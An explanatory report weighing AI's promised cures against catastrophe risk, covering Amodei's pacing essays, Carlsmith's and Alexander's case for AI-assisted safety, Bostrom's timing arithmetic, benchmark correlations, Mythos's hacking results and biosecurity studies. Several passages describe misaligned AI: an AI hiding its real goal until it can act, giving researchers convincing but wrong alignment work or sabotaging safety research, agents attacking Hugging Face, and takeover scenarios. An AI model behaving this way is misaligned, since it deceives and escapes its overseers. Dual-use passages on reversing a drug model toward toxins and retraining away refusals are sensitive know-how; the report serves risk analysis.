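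He wants several independent defenses because none is reliable alone. In a hypothetical example, if each of three defenses misses 10% of dangerous flaws and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of the flaws get past all three. But if a model clever enough to evade one defense can usually evade the others, close to 10% get through. The case for optimism depends heavily on how independent the failures are, which nobody has been able to measure for an AI smarter than its makers.

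In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since rivals, above all authoritarian governments, would carry on. By September he had changed his mind about slowing, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up AI development, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

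He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits on the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. Today's models can misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

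On November 30 Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He says that the risks depend on how people build AI and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small," so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He still opposes a complete halt, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

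Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reported the news on LessWrong. One reader there asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one training run and moved on to the next stage. Another doubted that Amodei would sacrifice the company's reputation for such a small gain.

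### How much the delay buys

A six-week delay adds less than six weeks of safety, because research at the company continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He has more hope for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

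Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. That is far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei wants only an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year slowdown by democratic countries alone would therefore outlast that lead, unless they also slowed China down. Amodei hopes to do that by denying China advanced chips, which he said in January could gain a few years.

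In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes the more basic complaint that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that careful work can make the risk small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that doing the same things well will be enough for a superintelligence.

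Even if Amodei is right about careful work, he gives no probability for the condition "with the right choices", just as he gives none for "if we do this right" in his promise of cures. Suppose the chance that a capable AI causes a catastrophe is 0.5% if everyone who can build one makes the right choices, and 20% if they don't. To keep the overall chance under the limit of about 2% that applied to someone fairly confident of the cures, the right choices have to be at least 92% likely. Amodei complains in the same essays that competition pushes companies toward carelessness and that some have been negligent, so he gives readers little reason to think the right choices are that likely.

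He may not put it that high himself. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post recalled Amodei giving the chance of disaster as 15 to 25%, and thought this explained why Anthropic doesn't stop developing AI unilaterally. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic leads, but only 60% of the time when someone more reckless does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping. This reasoning is coherent, but anyone who accepts a 20% chance of disaster already believes that AI is dangerous.

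### AI that can help but cannot take over

A slowdown reduces the risk only if people learn something during it, and the hope is that AI will do much of the learning. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains this hope in terms of two feedback loops. In one, AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make the next AI safe, measure how dangerous it is, and hold it back when necessary. He expects trouble if the first loop runs much faster than the second.

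There may be a range of capability, which he calls a "sweet spot," between today's AI and an AI that could overpower humanity. AI in this range could greatly improve people's ability to deal with the danger, but could not disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions therefore widen the range. For example, an AI that could steal money, copy itself onto other computers and order a virus where security is poor might be unable to do any of these if other AIs had already found the software flaws, stockpiled vaccines and learned to spot intruders.

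The plan is to reach the range, stay in it as long as possible and use the AI to work on safety. Carlsmith thinks that people who can slow AI development for only a limited time may do best to do so in this range, because AI is less useful before it and may already be able to take over after it. But he warns that a company racing toward that point while promising to slow down at the last moment deserves suspicion.

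Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) whether an AI that could kill everyone will come before one that could work out how to prevent this. He expects the helpful AI first, because it wouldn't need to be nearly as clever. The dangerous AI would have to invent its weapons alone and in secret while people tried to catch it, whereas the helpful one would have all the computers, data and human colleagues it wanted. He suggests that millions of AIs as able as Einstein might solve alignment, or might at least have a vaccine ready before anyone could release the virus.

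His main worry is that the AI helpers could secretly work against the researchers. He imagines a robot whose makers trained it to bake cake. Because of a flaw in its training, its goal is a certain arrangement of sugar and fat, which cake provides fairly well and a useless crystal provides better. A clever robot would keep baking cake until it had a chance to make crystals, because people would retrain it if it asked for them. If researchers asked such an AI to solve alignment, it could give them a convincing but wrong answer.

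Alexander thought the helpers would come first and still put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33%. Among the estimates he listed from other people who took the danger seriously, the lowest was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2%, twice the 1% that counted as "little danger" in the earlier figures. Believing that the useful range exists is therefore very different from believing that AI is safe.

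### What the range depends on

The range exists only if AI becomes able to help before it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that it won't, because an AI that understands computers, people and its own workings well enough to secure the world may understand them well enough to conquer it. Alexander thinks this depends partly on how hard it is to invent a decisive weapon. If an AI slightly smarter than the best human scientists could design tiny self-copying machines, very little time would pass between AI being able to help and being able to take over. If such machines are impossible, an AI would need control of factories and power stations before it could do without people, and it would have to gain that control while people were watching.

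People also have to get honest work out of the AI. They can fail even if the AI is loyal, because they may not be able to tell good safety research from bad, and so can't reward the good research. A disloyal AI could make things worse by doing excellent work on making AI more capable and poor work on making it safe. Both problems are smaller if answers are easier to check than to find. Alexander notes that it took someone like Newton to invent calculus, but many high school students can confirm that it works. He is more hopeful about tools for reading an AI's thoughts than about a finished theory of alignment, because researchers could try the tools on many different AIs and see whether they worked. But a flawed theory can pass nearly every check for a long time, as Newton's theory of gravity did for two centuries before Einstein found what was wrong with it.

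The range will last only if capability rises gradually or people hold it back. If AI would cross the range in six months at full speed, halving the speed gives a year. Amodei reports that AI is now speeding up its own development, which suggests that AI will cross the range, if there is one, in less time. This is why he wants a speed limit. Companies also have to spend the time on safety, even when they could earn more by improving their products. Alexander adds that when people catch the first traitor, they would have to react sensibly and not assume that the other robots of the same model are fine.

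Even a long stay in the range would only prepare people to leave it. Amodei says a country of geniuses could probably take over the world if it chose to, so the AI he expects to find the cures is above the range. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. They can enter it safely only if their work in the range has given them good reason to trust that the AI will make that choice. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizes Amodei for writing as if AI will become modestly more capable and then mostly stop improving. If that criticism is right, an alignment method that works for the first geniuses would also have to work for whatever they build next.

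On this view, someone can consistently expect both cures and safety if they believe that alignment research will succeed and that every developer with a dangerous AI will use the results. But that research isn't finished, and anyone who puts the overall danger below 1% has to be far more confident of both beliefs than Amodei and Alexander appear to be.

### A risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make people worry about superintelligence, through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks how much danger would be worth accepting for the sake of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. The disease stands for aging and everything else that kills people, which would still threaten them if superintelligence were not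 built.

The simplest version of his calculation compares years of life. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if nothing goes wrong. The larger figure is roughly what people would get if they stopped aging and kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07%. If things do go wrong, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of catastrophe, building the AI gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever

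p < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.97

So a person who cares only about the expected number of years should accept any risk below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk stays high even if a 1,400-year lifespan is unlikely. If a superintelligence that spares humanity has only a 10% chance of also ending aging, and people otherwise get their usual 40 years, the expected lifespan without a catastrophe is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 77%.

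### The price of a year's delay

That calculation compares only now and never, but people can also wait. Suppose the chance of dying in a given year is 1% (the real figure for the whole world is a little lower) and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If people wait a year, 1% of them die in the meantime. A fifth of those would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so waiting loses 0.8% of the possible gain. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points, to below 19.2%.

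This test is much easier to pass than one might think from the 97% figure. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, then by Bostrom's arithmetic it is better to wait. A two-year delay that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would raise the share of people who reach the long life from 80% to about 88%, after subtracting those who died during the delay.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when safety research slows down. Suppose each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The risk falls from 20% to 16% in the first year, to 12.8% in the second, and to about 4.2% after seven. An eighth year would remove only another 0.8 points, while the deaths during that year would be equivalent to nearly a full point of risk. Someone following this rule would therefore wait seven years and then switch the machine on, even though it would still have about a 1 in 24 chance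 of killing everybody.

In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to move fast until a superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Much like Carlsmith, he reasons that safety work achieves most when researchers can work with the real system or something close to it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

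### Why extra years count for more than extra money

Economists had already made similar calculations about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year it runs. People can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Jones asks how long they should let it run.

Whether AI is worth the risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have a lot. The model values a year of life at today's income at 6, in units where a 1% rise in income adds 0.01. In one version, every doubling of income adds the same amount, however rich people already are. Running the AI for T years is then worth e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T), the chance of surviving times the value of a year of life afterward. This is highest when T is 40. Running the AI that long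 would make survivors about 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

In a more cautious version, each doubling of income adds half as much to the value of a year as the one before, so that value can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The best time to switch the AI off is then after about four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57% and the total risk has reached about 4%. With the same AI and the same danger, this different attitude to wealth cuts the acceptable risk to about an eighth of its earlier level.

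Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. A hundredth car adds very little to someone who has 99, but another healthy year is worth about as much as the last one. The same arithmetic gives the highest single gamble with extinction that each prize would justify:

| What survivors gain | How they value it | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Every year counts equally | 97% |
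| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Four times the years are worth twice as much | 83% |
| 110 years of life instead of 40 | Every year counts equally | 64% |
| Unlimited wealth, same lifespan | Each doubling of income adds half as much as the last | 14% |
| Unlimited wealth, same lifespan | Each doubling of income adds a quarter as much as the last | 8% |

The third row is roughly what someone who is now 40 would get under Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan. The argument that AI is worth a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine, and an optimist who expects great riches but doubts the cures can't use it.

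Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where "p(doom)" is the common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare scenarios of extinction and abundance and ask what a typical person would choose. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending far more on safety than the world does now, and that in some cases the person would prefer that nobody build the AI. As in Jones's model, someone who would gain little from being very rich has little reason to risk extinction for it.

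### Other people's lives

These calculations mostly leave out people who have not been born. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all those lives. Bostrom himself made this argument in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that, for someone who counts future lives fully, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The 2026 paper deliberately leaves those lives out, so the two papers don't contradict each other, but their practical conclusions are very different. People who want faster AI reply that if every possible future person counts, the eight billion people alive today count for almost nothing, which no decent morality can accept. Even a reader who agrees with them may care a little about future people, which is enough to lower the 97%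 figure a lot.

The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient agrees to an operation and risks only his own life, while an AI company would be risking everyone's. People of different ages would also be best served by different launch dates. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a young woman with a 0.1% chance of dying this year gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. For an old man with a 5% chance of dying this year, the cut has to be more than about 4.2 points. The old man can fairly answer that he did not consent to the delay either, and that a government that blocks a cure shares some responsibility when he dies. But a delay leaves him with the risks he already had, whereas a catastrophe would also kill healthy people who had not asked for a cure.

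Some people with a personal reason to hurry would still rather wait. Pierson, who wrote the 2026 Atlantic essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, carries a mutation that makes cancer more likely, and might be among the first to gain from a cure. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting is still in her own interest if she thinks it makes AI enough safer. Someone with a 2% yearly chance of death would gain from waiting a year if the wait cut a 20% risk from AI by more than about 1.6 percentage points. Amodei has similar reasons for impatience, and he describes them in the essay where he asks the industry to slow down. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived an early cancer. Neither he nor Pierson can speak for patients who have only months to live.

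These objections, however strong, are to taking the gamble. Its defenders don't contradict themselves, because they never claimed that AI poses little danger. The inconsistency returns only if someone goes from "the risk is worth taking" to "the risk is small." Bostrom's figures can't support that step, because a gamble worth taking at a 97% risk would also be worth taking if the true risk were 1% or 90%.

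## Whether the abilities to cure and to harm can be separated

Much of the disagreement so far depends on whether an AI can become able to cure without also becoming able to harm. If it can, P(D given K), the chance that a cure-finding AI is able to cause a catastrophe, could be low, and the optimist would not have to trust the dispositions of the AI or of everyone who uses it. If it can't, that probability stays near the 90% in the earlier example, and safety depends on what the AI and its users choose to do. Yudkowsky had no measurements in 2021, when he compared science and conquest to driving red and blue cars. Researchers have since collected some, but none from an AI that can cure aging, because nobody has built one.

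### One factor behind many scores

Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. The same models tend to do well on benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, bugs to fix in real software, and competition-style mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common and found a median correlation of 0.73. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically, and 0 that one ranking would not help predict the other.) The median was 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind.

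Psychologists noticed this pattern in people more than a century ago. Children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and Charles Spearman called the common factor g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies Spearman's idea to 39 AI models and stresses that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. An AI might have many abilities even if its skill at one were unrelated to its skill at another. The correlations matter more for the linking premise because they might show whether progress toward cures also brings harmful abilities.

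Researchers usually extract such a factor with principal component analysis. They arrange the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation among the models as possible. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the best sum would account for only about a tenth of the variation. If every pair of the ten had a correlation of 0.5, it would account for 55%. They then repeat the process on the remaining variation.

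Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023. The first factor, a weighted sum of the scores, accounts for about half the variation. All its weights are positive, and the larger ones are fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average. The second factor is much smaller and barely exceeds what the same procedure finds in random numbers. Models that score high on this second factor are good at office work and at operating a computer, but weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The remaining factors look like noise.

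Half is a lot for one number to account for, but part of the explanation is uninteresting. The models span several years, and newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, much as adults beat small children at arithmetic and running. Few models had taken every test, so Epoch AI also filled gaps in the table using the scores of similar models, which may make the results look more uniform than they are. The result also depends on the choice of tests. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found a single factor while the other found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling).

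Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. The Claude factor is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Yudkowsky has pointed to GPT-3 as evidence on the other side. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains, but GPT-3 could do many kinds of tasks after only learning to predict text.

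In the deep world, an AI good enough at biology to end aging would also be good at hacking and designing weapons, whether or not its developers wanted that. In the contingent world, a developer could in principle develop the medical abilities without the harmful ones. But the leading companies make their money from general-purpose models, so their models could acquire both kinds of ability in either world.

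*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, used the same kind of analysis to argue that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly tracked general ability. The models it covered are long out of date, and the events of 2026 were a more direct test.

### Mathematics and hacking in 2026

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics "without killing us all," as Ngo put it. Yudkowsky replied that his view of intelligence ruled out very little. He thought an AI with the intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

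The mathematical progress has now happened in two AI results, neither of which led to a catastrophe. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations for fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On November 23, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The result means that, of two particular ways to combine a square table of numbers into a single number, one has no shortcut like the one that makes the other easy to compute.

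This supports Ngo, with a qualification. He had imagined a system trained to prove theorems that might understand mathematics better than any human but know little else. The agents of 2026 run on general-purpose models, so ignorance of other subjects can't explain why they were harmless. Their success shows that an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without trying to conquer anyone, at least so far, but it isn't evidence that such models are unable to do harm. The agents also worked without patients or a laboratory, which a search for cures would need.

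In the same year, AI became much better at hacking. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model. According to CSIS, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and offered a version, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations so that they could fix their software first.

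Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) reviews the public evidence on two hacking skills, finding a flaw in a program and working out how to exploit it. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos and partly because several of the tests had become too easy to show a difference between two very good models.

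Mythos's skill at finding flaws is harder to judge, because every suitable benchmark had become too easy. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations had publicly disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and a bigger search would have found more of them even with an older model. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos examined curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is unclear.

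The British government's AI Security Institute describes the model as a step up from its predecessors in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and significantly better at simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, as the journalist Quinn reported.

General-purpose models that could solve famous mathematical problems thus appeared within months of general-purpose models that could break into browsers, roughly as one would expect from Yudkowsky's comparison. But the same result could occur if the link between these abilities were contingent on how models are trained. Companies train their models intensively on programming, which is closely related to hacking because repairing a dangerous mistake in code requires recognizing it.

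The ability to exploit flaws seems to have made Mythos more useful to defenders. A model that can write a working attack can confirm that a suspected flaw is real before a person spends a day on it. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false alarms may have been one of the main practical advantages of Mythos. An AI company that removed this ability would therefore have a worse tool for protecting hospitals and banks.

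The virtual biologist in Amodei's forecast would need to write software to analyze its data, so it would have programming skills, which are closer to hacking than medical knowledge is. A model that knew only medicine might never learn to break into computer systems.

### A drug-design model in reverse

Relying on specialized models for cures may not avoid this problem altogether, even though a model such as AlphaFold can't hack anything. One reason to think so is an experiment, described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022), in which a small drug company tried to misuse its own software.

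The program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewards molecules predicted to have the desired effect in the body and penalizes those predicted to be toxic, which steers the search toward molecules likely to be both effective and safe. The researchers reversed the penalty so that predicted toxicity earned points. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 candidates, including VX, a nerve agent developed as a chemical weapon, and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. The researchers then shut the experiment down and kept the results "under lock and key" (quoted in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs.

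The company did not need to change its normal work much. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company had previously used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

The experiment produced only a list of candidates, though, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, points out. It showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted. Models of this kind make mistakes, as the one that misjudged hundreds of enzymes did. The reappearance of VX suggests that the search was heading towards real poisons, but VX was already known, so finding it again gave nobody a new weapon. Someone would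 still have to make a substance, keep it stable and release it without being caught or killed. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained chemists and a well-known nerve agent, killed only a little over 20 people with it, which was terrible but very far from a catastrophe in the sense that matters here.

The experiment is better evidence about whether the abilities can be separated than about how large the danger is. MegaSyn could search for poisons because its makers had trained it to recognize them in order to protect patients. Javorsky cites toxicity prediction as an example of what specialized medical AI does well. Removing that ability would make the model less useful to a poisoner, but also more likely to recommend a harmful drug. Nielsen invokes von Neumann's comparison of harmful and useful techniques to lions and lambs, and in this case the same technique is both harmful and useful.

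### From test scores to the laboratory

Most of the promised cures depend on biology, and so do many of the worst fears about misuse. The best-known test of AI's knowledge in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. Beam, a model from November 2026, is among the highest scorers on the test's questions without images.

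The virologists who took the test might use the same skills to develop a vaccine. A high score for an AI is therefore encouraging for medicine as well as a reason to worry about misuse, but it doesn't show how much the AI can help anyone cure disease or cause harm.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied whether AI helps beginners with biology problems done at a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who could use leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the participants who used them, so the participants' involvement apparently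 lowered accuracy.

Laboratory work leaves less room for error than work on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they involved a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use. Half of them, chosen at random, could only search the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters.

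Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even made success less likely. There were clearer signs of help in the intermediate steps, where the group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

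Many people took the result as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation, which is that the AI often gave participants bad advice. They and their colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND found this by reviewing the participants' conversations with the AI. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them tried a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

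Those 29 may have been the most able participants, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial could show AI helping more. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for protection. Their argument draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than a new trial.

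The difficulty of laboratory work holds back both cures and weapons, but it holds back weapons more, because drug companies already employ thousands of people who know how to run an experiment, whereas most terrorists have no such help. An AI that provides knowledge but can't do the physical work should therefore help medicine more than it helps terrorists. Amodei's virtual biologist would reduce this advantage because it could also direct the experiments. The advantage also doesn't protect anyone from a trained biologist with bad intentions, and both of these trials recruited beginners.

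### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One way to separate the two abilities is to teach an AI only the useful one. Developers usually train a model on nearly everything instead, then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can undo the refusals because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Esvelt found that this could be done for a few hundred dollars. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

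They trained several language models from scratch, all small by the standards of the leading companies. To filter the training data, they compiled a list of words common in writing about dangerous biology, such as "pathogen." The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these words, between 8 and 9% of the documents. For the last stage of training, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to an AI trained to tell worrying texts from ordinary biology, and removed about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

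O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on subjects related to biological weapons. A model could get 46% on the standard multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers used a version in which the models could not compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still lacked most of the relevant knowledge after further training on about 300 million word fragments of text about the filtered subjects. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such training as earlier safeguards.

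The models lost nothing measurable in subjects outside biology. The effect on harmless biology is less certain. The researchers wanted their models to keep what students learn in high school and college biology, and they report only minor effects on general knowledge overall. But they left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of harmless knowledge, because those subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material. Doctors need both subjects to treat infections and inherited diseases, so it is unclear from the experiment how much medical knowledge the filter removed. The models were also far too weak to do medical research, even without the filter.

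The separation broke down when a question came with a passage containing the answer, since the filtered models then did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem. But none of the defenses withstood someone who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues add that an AI may offer limited extra help in such cases, since people who can find the text can read it themselves. This is reassuring about a small model that can do little more than repeat the text, but less so about an AI that understands it better than any human reader.

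The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, and the chip company Nvidia tried something similar with Evo 2, a model that learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained it on more than 128,000 genomes from every branch of life but deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) note in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. According to ScienceBlog, it did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses.

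The model kept much of its useful ability. *Evo 2 Trained on 128,000 Genomes Can Now Design Bacterial-Scale DNA* (2026) reports that in early tests it was more than 90% accurate at predicting whether mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. ScienceBlog also describes new viruses, designed with AI, that attack bacteria. Sixteen of them, about 5.6% of the designs, worked and didn't attack unrelated bacteria. Such viruses might eventually treat infections that antibiotics can't.

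Most of the loss fell on people who study human viruses, including those who want to prevent the diseases these viruses cause. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* attributes the limited use of such models in virology to both technical and safety problems, and presents LucaVirus, a model made specifically for viruses. Another team can therefore include viruses that one team left out of its training data. Evo 2 is also open source, so people with the right data and skills could train it further. Leaving the viruses out makes misuse slower and harder but can't prevent it.

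The exclusion may also explain less of Evo 2's weakness with human viruses than it seems to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, finds in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that large biological models in general still have trouble predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. So some of the weakness might remain even if Evo 2's makers had included human viruses, and later models may not share it. NTI adds that tools built for one purpose still outperform the large models on specific tasks. That supports Javorsky's preference for specialized models, but according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general-purpose AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work by operating specialized tools themselves.

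Withholding data would work better if everyone did it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to protect the riskiest biological data the way hospitals protect health records. The plan could cover new data, but nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

### Choosing who gets the answers

Developers can also leave an AI's abilities intact and limit who may use them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, calls this differential access. According to Trump and colleagues, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, who reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws, and then extended the program to about 150 more organizations. OpenAI has a comparable program for biology, Rosalind Biodefense, for developers and government partners who work on pandemic preparedness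 and similar problems.

Some limits apply to particular questions instead. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the public website for AlphaFold 3, a later version of the program, doesn't predict the structures of certain viral proteins. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining methods by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and keeping that knowledge in a separate library that only trusted users could open. A trusted vaccine researcher could then get a full answer, while a stranger's answer would come from the model without the library.

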